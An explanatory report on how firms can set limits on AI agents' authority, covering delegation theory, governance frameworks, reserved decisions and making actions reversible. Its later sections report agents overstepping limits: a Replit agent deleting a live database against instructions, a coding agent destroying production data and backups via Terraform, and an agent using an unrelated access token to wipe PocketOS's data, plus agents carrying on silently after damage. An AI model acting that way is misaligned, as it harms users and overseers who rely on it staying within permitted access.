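The economist Bengt Holmström worked out the basic theory of such limits in a 1977 thesis and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). In his model, a principal, such as a manager, relies on a delegate who knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the delegate to behave better, and can only choose which decisions to permit. The delegate then picks a favourite from the permitted set.

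Suppose the firm needs $\theta$ cases of glasses this month. Only the agent knows $\theta$, and it likes to order $b$ cases too many. With a cap of $c$ cases, it orders $\theta + b$ or $c$, whichever is smaller. If the harm from an order grows with the square of its distance from $\theta$, the best cap satisfies

$$c = E[\theta \mid \theta + b \ge c].$$

The cap should equal the average need in the months when the agent reaches it. If the cap were lower, the firm's shortages of glasses in those months would outweigh its surpluses, and it would gain by raising the cap.

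If every need from 0 to 1,000 cases is equally likely, the agent reaches the cap when $\theta$ is between $c - b$ and 1,000. The average need in that range is $(c - b + 1{,}000)/2$. Setting this equal to $c$ gives $c = 1{,}000 - b$. The table compares the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of three ways of ordering.

| Cases the agent adds | Best cap | Error with no cap | Error with the best cap | Error if the manager always orders 500 |
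|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 100 | 93 | 289 |
| 300 | 700 | 300 | 232 | 289 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 289 | 289 |

An agent that adds 300 cases to each order does worse than a manager who knows nothing about this month's demand, but it does better than the manager if its orders are capped. The cap lets the firm use the agent's knowledge in ordinary months and limits its orders in the months when it would over-order most. If the agent adds 500 cases, letting it order more than 500 does as much harm as good, so the manager may as well fix the order.

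An agent should have more freedom when the need is harder to predict. If the firm always needed between 400 and 600 cases, an agent that ordered 100 more than needed would be no better than a fixed order of 500. A slightly biased agent may be worth using for seasonal glassware but not for napkins that sell at a steady rate.

Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek showed in *Optimal Delegation* (2008) that the best permitted set is a single interval, as it is here, when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Otherwise the principal can do better by forbidding choices in the middle. For example, a manager might allow orders of up to 200 cases or a full truckload of 1,000, but nothing in between. An agent that would have ordered 400 cases when 200 were needed might then order 200, because 1,000 is too many even for the agent. Such rules are harder to explain and require knowing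 the agent's preferences quite precisely, which may be one reason firms mostly use simple caps.

### How well the theory fits an AI agent

Some of the theory's assumptions suit an AI agent better than an employee. A firm can't use pay to influence an agent, so limits are among its main tools. The theory also requires the principal to stick to the permitted set, and software does this more reliably than a manager who makes exceptions for a persuasive colleague. But the firm can often reduce an agent's bias directly by changing its instructions or model, which the theory doesn't allow for.

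The assumption that the delegate knows the situation is weaker. The agent that ordered eggs for a café with no stove lacked information; it wasn't pursuing its own preferences. A cap still limits the loss from any one such error, but the formula above no longer gives the best level. The break-even calculation that produced the $2,000 limit is a better guide because it starts from the error rate and the loss.

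The agent's bias may also change when the firm updates the model or rewords its instructions, and the agent may not always order too much. A cap won't help if the agent orders too little or stops ordering, as agents did in some of the simulated companies. The wholesaler needs a separate alarm for when stock falls below the minimum and no order follows.

The basic theory covers a single choice along a single scale. Orders fit this fairly well, but a supplier contract has a price, a volume, a length and perhaps an exclusivity clause. A $20,000 contract that bars the wholesaler from buying glasses elsewhere could matter more than a $200,000 contract without that clause, so a cap on dollars alone would send the wrong one to the finance director. An agent can also make many commitments that each fall under the cap, so firms need limits on totals as well.

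Finally, the wholesaler's agent can ask a manager to approve an order above the cap, whereas the delegate in the theory has to settle for the cap. The manager can hold the request and find out whether the firm needs 950 cases. The less effort that review takes and the more accurate it is, the lower the firm can set the cap.

### Four current schemes for agents

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes an *Agent Capability and Authorization Profile* for each agent in each workflow. The profile's seven sections cover the agent's scope, context, authority, controls, test evidence, monitoring and sign-offs. Staff classify every action as permitted, conditional or prohibited, and list the consequential ones in a register that records how reversible each one is, its checkpoint and who approves it.

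Every boundary needs a technical enforcement point before the design of the controls is complete, and no critical boundary may depend solely on oversight by AI. The World Economic Forum also suggests spending caps and rate limits, mainly to contain the cost of running the agent itself. When one agent passes work to another, the second may do only what both agents' profiles allow. The wholesaler's purchasing agent therefore couldn't exceed its $2,000 limit by asking a sales agent with a $5,000 limit to place the order.

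In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (2026), Jonny Holmström, an information systems professor in Sweden, proposes a shorter document called a *delegation contract*, which is an internal record, not a legal agreement. The agent works at one of three tiers: it advises, it acts if specified checks pass, or it completes a defined class of routine actions without prior approval. In the main example, a billing agent may send a standard reply about an invoice once it has matched the customer's account to the ledger. It may not waive a fee, and it must escalate if a customer mentions hardship. The template has space for limits by dollar value, type of customer, type of record, jurisdiction and category of transaction.

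Jonny Holmström is particularly concerned about authority that nobody decided to grant. If an agent drafts replies on a screen with a one-click send button, staff under time pressure may start sending whatever it writes. The contract therefore requires a separate decision for each permission: reading records, drafting, sending messages, changing records and committing money.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how people and agents might delegate tasks to one another in large networks. It lists eleven characteristics of a task, including its criticality, its reversibility and how easily someone can verify the result. Agents could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but for high-stakes work they would get access only for the duration of the task, sometimes after a person approves it. Agents without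 an established reputation would face caps on the value of their transactions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build a reputation by accepting only easy tasks. They add that these controls aren't worthwhile for very small tasks, so short, predictable tasks with little at stake could bypass them.

Singapore's framework is the broadest of the four. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version in January, and IMDA revised it in May. The framework separates factors that affect the impact of a failure, such as access to sensitive data, from factors that affect its likelihood, such as the complexity of the task.

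None of the four ties an agent's limits directly to the organizational level of a decision, but each lets level in somewhere.

| Scheme | What mainly determines the limits | Where organizational level comes in |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum profile | Risk, reversibility, and whether the agent works across organizations | Each workflow has its own profile, so orders and contracts would have separate limits |
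| Delegation contract | Type of action and the evidence for it | It covers only recurrent work, which leaves out most strategic decisions |
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | Characteristics of the task and trust in the agent | Strategic tasks tend to be critical, long and hard to verify |
| Singapore's framework | Likelihood and impact of a failure | Senior leaders set the goals and permitted uses of agents |

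This matters most for tactical decisions that change a rule, such as the minimum stock level. A firm that filled in any of these documents based on amounts and reversibility could easily list such a change as permitted, since it involves no payment and is easy to reverse. The wholesaler can avoid this by adding a column for the other decisions each action would affect.

The evidence for the schemes is also limited. The first three are proposals, and none includes a comparison of firms that did and didn't adopt it. Singapore's framework includes case studies, but they describe what companies built and include little about the errors the limits prevented.

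### Evidence against approving all routine work

The best-known evidence on approving routine work comes from software. DORA, a research group now part of Google, surveys technology workers about how their teams release changes. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed more than 23,000 responses collected over four years. Some teams needed approval from a manager outside the team or a change-approval board for every change to a live system. Others needed it only for high-risk changes, relied on review by a colleague, or had no approval process.

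Teams that needed outside approval released changes less often, took longer to deliver them and were slower to recover from failures, yet their changes were no less likely to fail. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes did not correlate with performance. DORA's 2019 report found that organizations requiring formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and again found no sign that approval reduced failures. One explanation is that waiting for a board encourages teams to bundle many changes into one release, which makes faults harder to find.

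These are correlations, based on what volunteers reported about their own teams. An organization with old, fragile systems might release slowly and also set up a board because it fears failures, in which case abolishing the board wouldn't speed up releases. The surveys also measured how often changes failed, not how much damage they did. A board that prevented one disaster in ten years would hardly affect the failure rate, but it could easily save more money than it cost.

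Software teams can usually test a change automatically and reverse it within minutes, which a firm can't do with a payment. The surveys therefore support checking routine, reversible work with automatic tests or a colleague who knows the job, but they don't make a good case for letting an agent sign contracts.

Less human involvement isn't reliably better in purchasing either. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents in a simulated beer supply chain and found only a weak link between an agent's autonomy and its company's costs. More autonomy helped companies nearer the source of supply and harmed those nearer the customer. A firm shouldn't expect the same level of autonomy to suit all its agents, even when they do similar ordering work.

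### The wholesaler's matrix

The wholesaler can now write down its limits. The amounts are illustrative, like its other figures.

| Decision | What the agent may do alone | Who approves anything beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder a catalogue item from an approved supplier | Up to $2,000 an order, and up to three times the item's usual quantity | Purchasing manager to $10,000; finance director to $50,000; owner above that |
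| Number of orders | Up to 60 a day | Purchasing manager, before ordering resumes |
| Outstanding orders with one supplier | Up to $25,000 in total | Finance director |
| New supplier | Research and propose | Purchasing manager; an accounts clerk confirms the bank details |
| Supplier contract | Negotiate and draft | Purchasing manager to $100,000; finance director to $500,000; owner above that |
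| Contract with an exclusivity clause or a term over one year | Negotiate and draft | Finance director to $500,000; owner above that |
| Minimum stock levels and other ordering rules | Propose | Purchasing manager |
| Payments and suppliers' bank details | Nothing | Payment program, after a three-way match; accounts clerk for bank details |
| The limits in this table | Nothing | Owner |
| Closing a warehouse | Analyse and propose | The board, whatever the amount |

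The quantity limit catches mistakes that the dollar limit would miss. If drinking straws cost $0.45 a box, an order for 4,000 boxes instead of 40 comes to $1,800, which is still under the $2,000 limit. The daily limit of sixty orders should rarely interrupt normal work, since the usual number is forty, but it would stop an agent stuck in a loop. Sixty orders at $2,000 each would still cost $120,000 in a day, so the firm also needs a limit on total spending over a longer period.

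Each tier of approver should add something the tier below lacks. The finance director knows how much cash the firm has, which matters for a $30,000 order but not for a $3,000 one. If the finance director only repeats the manager's check, the firm should raise the manager's limit. The manager also needs a named deputy with the same limits, so that the agent cannot choose who approves its requests when the manager is away.

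Fixed amounts go out of date as prices rise. US law requires the government to adjust its purchasing thresholds for inflation every five years, and the 2025 adjustment raised the $10,000 micro-purchase threshold. If the wholesaler's prices rise by a fifth and its limit stays at $2,000, every order between about $1,670 and $2,000 at the old prices will start to need approval. The manager will then spend more time on the same orders, even though the agent is no more likely to get them wrong.

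## Choosing the decisions that stay with people

Most rows in the wholesaler's matrix depend on an amount of money, but the board decides whether to close a warehouse however much money is involved. The amount is a poor guide here because a firm can change direction while spending very little, for instance by letting a lease lapse. Companies and governments therefore reserve some decisions by type rather than by amount.

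### Lists that boards and governments keep

British companies commonly keep a schedule of matters reserved for the board. *Matters reserved for the board*, guidance from the Chartered Governance Institute, a professional body for company secretaries, explains that the full board must take some decisions and should keep others in the company's interests. The *Schedule of Matters Reserved for the Board* (2024) from GBG, an identity-verification company, covers strategic aims, business plans, annual budgets and any initiative likely to have a material impact on regulation or competition.

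A schedule also needs a rule for decisions it doesn't list. *Matters reserved to the Board* (2020), from CILEx Regulation, a regulator of legal professionals, delegates all of these to the chief executive. This suits an experienced chief executive, who would probably take an unforeseen but important question to the board anyway. An AI agent might not notice that the question was unusual, so people should keep every decision that the firm hasn't expressly given to the agent.

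The UK Treasury describes the kinds of decisions it wants to review instead of listing them all. Government departments may spend up to set limits without asking, but HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026) requires them to get Treasury consent for all "novel, contentious or repercussive" spending, even if the amount is small and the proposal looks like good value.

| Term | What it means for a department | A similar decision at the wholesaler |
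|---|---|---|
| Novel | The organization has not done this before | Selling to home cooks |
| Contentious | Parliament or the public would not expect it, or it carries a high risk of fraud or legal trouble | Cutting off a restaurant that is late with its payments |
| Repercussive | It sets a precedent or creates costs elsewhere in the public sector | Giving one customer 60 days to pay, which others would then ask for |

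Whether a purchase is novel depends on who is buying. Military equipment is routine for the Ministry of Defence but would be novel for the Department for Transport. *Spending controls* (2026), a separate government guide, gives using AI without in-house expertise as another example of novel spending.

The rule also generally covers pilots that could lead to significant further spending. Bezos's two-door test would let the wholesaler's agent start its marketplace trial because the trial is easily reversed, but the Treasury's test would require a person to approve it first because of the spending that could follow.

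The Treasury is keeping this rule while raising most departments' monetary limits for 2026–27. The Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* gives the threshold for novel, contentious and repercussive spending as £0.

The three terms are vague, and each department must judge for itself which proposals they cover. The Treasury makes one senior official, the accounting officer, answerable to auditors and Parliament for that judgement, and advises departments to consult it when in doubt. An agent has no career at risk if it misjudges a proposal, so the wholesaler should have someone else classify the agent's proposals.

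The US government requires federal employees to perform what it calls *inherently governmental functions* because of how closely these are tied to the public interest. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) lists examples that agencies may not give to contractors. Some are strategic, such as setting agency policy and budget priorities. Others, such as hiring an employee or awarding a contract, are routine but involve using public power over particular people or companies.

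Contractors can still do much of the preparation. They may write feasibility studies and strategy options and advise the board that selects a supplier, but they may not vote as members of that board. An agency can even let them buy supplies within a set price range, much as the wholesaler lets its agent reorder napkins.

Permitted work can come close to a reserved function, depending on how the contractor performs it and how officials manage it. Before seeking bids, an agency must confirm in writing that the contract includes no reserved functions, paying particular attention to how much the contract would limit officials' discretion. *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the regulation, keeps the list in plainer words. The list is about contractors and doesn't mention AI, but an organization could apply the same division between preparing options and choosing one to AI agents.

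### Which steps an agent may take

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps. *Initiation* is producing a proposal, *ratification* is choosing which proposals go ahead, *implementation* is carrying them out, and *monitoring* is measuring and rewarding the performance of the people responsible. Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation *decision management*, and ratification and monitoring *decision control*.

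"Separation of Ownership and Control" (Fama and Jensen, 1983) argues that when managers bear little of the financial result of their decisions, organizations protect the owners by separating management (proposing decisions and carrying them out) from control (approving and monitoring them). The owner of a small shop can do both, because a bad decision costs the owner's own money. An AI agent never bears a loss, so by this reasoning even the owner of a one-person business should keep control of the decisions an agent manages.

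Fama and Jensen were mainly worried about managers who serve themselves at the owners' expense. But separating the steps also helps when an agent misreads a goal or lacks a fact, if the people in control have their own information. The table applies the four steps to the warehouse closure.

| Step | What the agent may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Look for options, estimate costs and draft plans | Setting the goal, adding alternatives and authorizing any talks with outsiders |
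| Ratification | Answer questions and list the plan's assumptions | The board's vote |
| Implementation | Carry out approved tasks within its limits, such as moving stock | Ending leases and dismissing staff |
| Monitoring | Collect figures | Choosing the measures, judging the results and deciding whether to stop |

This fits MIT CISR's advice that people should lead strategic decisions while agents analyse and recommend. A napkin order needs much less human involvement. The agent proposes and places it, a program checks it against the limits, and a person looks at a sample of these orders.

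Work done during initiation can leave the board without a real choice. The Treasury requires departments to get authority before they enter certain negotiations or announce a preferred bidder, because either step could make it hard to refuse the spending later. The wholesaler's agent can email outsiders, so it might ask a landlord about ending a lease early. The landlord might then promise the building to another tenant before the board met, which could make staying impossible. The agent should therefore be free to research a closure but need a person's permission to discuss one with anybody outside the firm.

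Monitoring has a similar weakness if the agent both carries out the plan and reports on it. The board should choose its measures before it votes and get the figures from the finance director. Fama and Jensen expect boards to ask lower-level managers about the proposals and performance of top managers. The wholesaler's directors could likewise ask the delivery drivers, who may know which restaurants rely on a nearby warehouse.

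### What the law requires

The law reserves less for people than these lists do. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a natural person, so an AI agent can't sit on the board. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. The others may be companies, but they can't be AI systems, which are neither people nor companies.

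Neither rule stops directors from taking an agent's advice. But UK directors have a duty to exercise independent judgement, which a board could breach by adopting every recommendation without considering it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each decision in advance, though for some uses of biometric identification two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

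These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Having an employee sign off on the result may therefore not be enough to avoid the rule.

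The rules on directors apply at the top of an organization, since they concern who holds office there, whereas the two EU rules depend mainly on how a decision affects individuals, at whatever level it is made. If the wholesaler were in the EU, neither EU rule would cover the choice to close its warehouses. But an AI system that chose which warehouse workers to dismiss would count as high-risk under the AI Act, and Article 22 could also apply if nobody reviewed its choices.

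### An AI minister and an AI board member

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would gradually take over decisions on government tenders. Formally, it had no independent authority, because a presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it. Albania's information society agency had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

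More than a year later, people still decide who wins contracts. At a 2026 presentation, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system, in which Diella would gather each bidder's records from more than 40 public registers and supervise technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Decision-making would "remain human", according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the presentation. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has also announced a second assistant, Gjoni.

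Even this smaller role could have a lot of influence. If only one company can meet a technical specification, the tender is effectively settled before any official chooses a winner.

The people who build such a system also have power over it. Diella was meant to fight corruption in procurement, but by its first anniversary the agency that developed it was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The investigation doesn't show that anyone tampered with Diella. But an AI system that could not take a bribe would still follow whatever instructions its developers gave it, so someone independent of the developers needs to control changes to those instructions.

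Samruk-Kazyna, a state holding company that controls many of Kazakhstan's largest oil, uranium, railway and energy businesses, gave its AI system more formal power. In October 2025 it announced that the system, SKAI, had joined its board as a voting member. SKAI's vote can change a result only when the other members are almost evenly split, and the prime minister chairs the board.

In November 2026 investigators detained Samruk-Kazyna's chief executive on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, and a successor took over on 1 December. That day, Kazakhstan's president called the company "a symbol of economic inefficiency" and gave officials a month to propose reforms. Smolina (2026) explains in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that the government helps set investment priorities for the company's businesses, while their results depend heavily on regulated prices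 and the cost of government programmes. A board member can vote only on matters that reach the board, and voting well can't change those conditions. The detention is therefore weak evidence about how well SKAI performed.

Neither case tests how well an AI system would make top-level decisions, because people kept control of the outcomes. A firm can judge how much power an agent has by looking at which of the four steps it performs, whatever its title.

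### Should people keep these decisions permanently?

One argument for permanently reserving some decisions for people is that people can be held accountable. Shareholders can remove a director, courts can order the director to pay damages, and employees can demand an explanation. The wholesaler could switch off an agent that ruined it, but that would not compensate anyone.

The other main argument is legitimacy. When the wholesaler's owner and manager disagree about what the firm is for, someone with a recognized right to choose has to settle it. Both arguments would still apply even if agents became much better than people at predicting each plan's results.

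Accountability does not necessarily require a vote on every decision, though. A board answers for many things its chief executive does without consulting it. And a director who signs whatever an agent recommends may take the blame without having had much control.

Reserving decisions also causes delay. HM Treasury's *Letter from Chief Secretary to the Treasury* lists faster decisions as one aim of the recent spending reforms, which also remove duplicate controls. If the wholesaler's board meets four times a year, a marketplace could withdraw a good offer before the directors saw it. However, a board can reduce the delay without giving up the decision. CILEx Regulation exempts urgent matters from its list, and the wholesaler's board could authorize any two directors to decide urgent matters between meetings.

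A harder objection is that people are often bad at strategy. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt, nearly all of Xerox's major rivals missed the market for photocopying, and Samruk-Kazyna's reforms since 2014 have been largely unsuccessful. If agents became clearly better strategists than directors, keeping the vote with people would lose firms money and put employees out of work.

Current evidence doesn't support giving agents the vote on those grounds. AI systems have caught up with professional forecasters, but they still often bankrupt the simulated companies they run, and no firm makes enough strategic decisions to build a useful record. The weakness of human strategists is a better reason to use agents more during initiation and monitoring. The wholesaler's agent could look for markets the directors have missed, criticize the directors' plans, and propose some of its own.

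### Putting a decision on the list and taking it off

The wholesaler can ask five questions about each type of decision and reserve it for people if any answer is yes.

1. Does the law or the company's constitution require a person to decide?
2. Would the decision change the firm's goals, or the rules and limits under which the agent works?
3. Is it new to the firm, so that there is no record of similar decisions?
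4. Would it set a precedent, or lead to commitments that would be hard to refuse later?
5. Would the people it affects reasonably expect a named person to answer for it?

For a routine napkin order, the answer to all five questions is no. The answer is yes to the second question for raising the minimum stock level, to the third and fourth for the marketplace trial, and to the fifth for dismissing a driver. The purchasing manager can make the reserved decisions about the stock level and the trial, but the board should decide whether to close the warehouses, because closing them would change what the firm does and affect nearly everyone who works there.

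A nervous manager could answer yes to these questions for almost any decision, and a long list would bring back the problem of too many approvals. The firm should therefore write down which question led it to list each decision, since that reason also determines what could justify removing the decision later.

If a decision stays with people because of the law, the firm's goals or the expectations of those affected, the agent's good record isn't a reason to hand it over. That should happen only if the law changes or the people entitled to decide choose to give it up. If a decision stays with people because it was new or might lead to further commitments, experience can justify handing it to the agent.

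HM Treasury has a useful method for doing this gradually. Its *Delegated authority guidance* lets departments go ahead with some categories of spending if a transaction meets every agreed criterion. If it fails any of them, departments must treat the transaction as novel, contentious or repercussive and ask for approval. The Treasury can also approve some spending in advance against detailed, objective criteria and then check occasional samples.

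Suppose the wholesaler runs thirty small marketplace trials, each approved by the manager, and none goes seriously wrong. By the earlier rule of thumb, the agent's error rate is probably below 10%. If a bad trial loses at most $3,000, thirty more trials at a 10% error rate would lose at most $9,000 on average. The manager could then let the agent start trials alone if they cost less than $3,000, end within thirty days, and involve no hiring and no contract that outlasts the trial. Any other trial would need the manager's approval, and the agent's permission would expire after six months unless the manager renewed it. The board would still decide whether the firm should become a retailer.

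## Making actions reversible

The manager's conditions for the marketplace trials, such as a thirty-day limit and no hiring, let the wholesaler stop a trial and end up roughly where it started. Firms can often make other actions reversible too. A mistaken order for glasses costs much less if the contract includes a right of return. Making an action easier to undo lowers the unrecoverable loss *U*, and therefore how much review the action needs.

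### Four parts of reversibility

Calling a decision a one-way or a two-way door leaves out much of what a firm needs to know. It also has to ask how much of the effect it can undo, what that costs, how long the opportunity lasts, and whether anyone will notice the mistake by then. Suppose a mistake causes a loss *L*, and the firm can recover a share *r* of it at a cost *k* if somebody notices in time, which happens with probability *q*. The average unrecoverable loss is then

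$$U = L - q(rL - k).$$

For example, the agent might order $1,000 worth of glasses that the wholesaler can't sell. The supplier refunds 90% within 14 days, and return freight costs $100. If the wholesaler always noticed such mistakes in time, it would lose $200 on each. If it noticed only half of them in time, it would lose $600 on average. A full refund would reduce this average only to $550, while inspecting deliveries on arrival, so that the wholesaler catches 90% of mistakes in time, would reduce it to $280.

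*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases where it was clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but about one in six noticed late or not at all. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People seldom post about mistakes they fixed quickly, so the study probably overstates how often the damage is permanent.

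### What counts as undoing

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or person who made the change must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen the change or acted on it. Returning an order doesn't qualify because the supplier has to cooperate. The paper also sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests a default rule for each.

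| Class | Default rule | Example at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Act | Reading the stock database |
| Restorable | Act, then notify someone | Editing a private file that has a saved copy |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | Ask, or act within an approved budget | Ordering goods with a right of return |
| Hard to recover | Ask each time | Changing who can use the payment system |
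| Irreversible | Never act without authorization | Emailing a supplier |

Checking whether an action can be reversed doesn't replace estimating how much harm it could do, which Waghmare and Sufi treat as a separate question. An agent can't undo an email it has sent to a supplier, but most such emails are harmless, and an agent that needed permission for each one could hardly do its job.

People can also disagree about reversibility classes. Sufi rated 148 software tools with an AI model's help, and only 75 of the ratings matched the project's own draft. In 67 of the other 73, Sufi rated the tool's actions as harder to undo than the draft had. Sufi approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches, so the ratings were not an independent check, but they suggest that first impressions of reversibility may be too optimistic.

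A task with several steps is only as reversible as its least reversible step. If the agent reserves glasses, books a truck and wires a deposit, the wholesaler might cancel the first two for free and still lose the deposit. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a guard on this principle in *POLAR*. The guard scores each step from 0 to 1 according to how well a known action could undo it, gives the whole sequence the lowest score, and refuses anything that scores below 0.8.

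In simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, the guard improved results in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. One model's average score in retail fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measured how well agents completed tasks, so they may have missed some harm that the guard prevented. But refusing actions that are hard to undo can make an agent much less useful, which is a good reason to make those actions easier to undo.

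### Drafts and separate copies

One way to make an agent's actions reversible is to let it prepare work that has no effect yet. The wholesaler's agent could save its emails as drafts and hold its orders until four o'clock, so a person or a checking program could delete a bad one before it went out.

Zhong and colleagues did something similar for files. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and records what each command altered. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS needed less input from the user and succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without it.

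A *staging copy* is a separate version of a system where an agent can test changes. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, which had told it many times to change nothing without permission. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident in two versions, one where the software's tests used the live database and one where they used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions in the first version and in none of the 15 sessions in the second. After the incident, Replit's chief executive said the company had begun separating test and live databases automatically (The Stack, 2025).

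A staging copy can't reproduce everything. The wholesaler can copy its stock database but not its suppliers, so a practice order won't reveal that a supplier has run out of glasses.

### Backups the agent can't delete

An agent eventually has to change the live system, and the firm then needs a way to recover from the agent's mistakes. In two incidents in early 2026, agents deleted the backups along with the data.

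In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, who blogs as alexeyondata, describes using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a website to Amazon's cloud in February. He let the agent run Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems using a file that lists what already exists. The file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates of running systems. While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev gave it an archive containing the old file. The agent loaded the file and told Terraform to destroy everything listed in it, including the live platform for DataTalks.Club's online courses.

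The command deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The agent had advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but Grigorev had combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and a program restores one every day to check that it works. The agent can no longer run Terraform commands. Grigorev reviews every plan and runs the commands by hand.

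In April, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a staging copy when it hit a problem with a login credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The firm's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but that it gave access to the whole account. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups stored in the same volume.

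Crane wrote that Railway didn't offer tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that it did, but admitted that the option wasn't obvious. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to cancel such a deletion, but its API deleted the data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

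Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, but the recovery came too late to prevent disruption. For more than a day, PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup, so the rental firms had no record of the bookings when people arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

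In both cases, the data survived because the hosting company could recover something its customer could not. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the means of recovery where a failure cannot affect them. The wholesaler could store its backups in a separate account and never give the agent the password.

Restoring a backup can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi tested cases where an agent edits a file and someone else then changes another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but erased the later change every time. A method that compared the versions kept the later change unless both edits affected the same line. In that case, it left the file for a person to sort out. If the wholesaler restored Monday's stock database on Wednesday, it would lose the records of two days of sales and deliveries, so it should keep a separate log to re-enter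 them from.

### Delays, small batches and caps

Delaying a payment gives people more time to notice a mistake before the money leaves. The wholesaler's payment program could hold any payment to a new bank account for three working days and notify the supplier at its old email address. If a thief had sent the new details, the real supplier could object before the wholesaler lost $180,000. Delaying every payment could be expensive, though. If the supplier offered a 2% discount for paying promptly, the wholesaler would give up $3,600 on that invoice.

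A small first batch limits the damage while the firm finds out whether something works. After a change to the agent's model, the wholesaler could let the agent place ten orders and check them on delivery before allowing more. If the change caused a fault in one order in five, the batch would have an 89% chance of including at least one bad order. For a fault in one order in a hundred, the chance would be only 10%.

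A cap on the rate of actions limits how many mistakes can accumulate before anyone notices. If the agent can place *m* orders a day and an error takes *t* days to notice, there could be *m* × *t* bad orders to undo. The wholesaler allows sixty orders a day, so if it takes two days to notice a fault, it could have to return 120 orders. If it could handle only sixty returns, it would need to notice faults within a day. Lowering the cap to thirty orders a day would also limit returns to sixty over two days, but the wholesaler usually places forty orders a day.

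### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because it had no automatic way to stop a faulty program (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight accepted this order from the SEC, the US financial regulator, without admitting or denying its findings.

The program, which used fixed rules rather than AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, and on the missed server the switch still activated it. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, so the function kept sending orders. Installing the code in stages was similar to starting with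 a small batch, but it didn't expose the fault because the trading scheme that used the switch didn't start until 1 August.

That morning, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the program sending the orders. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

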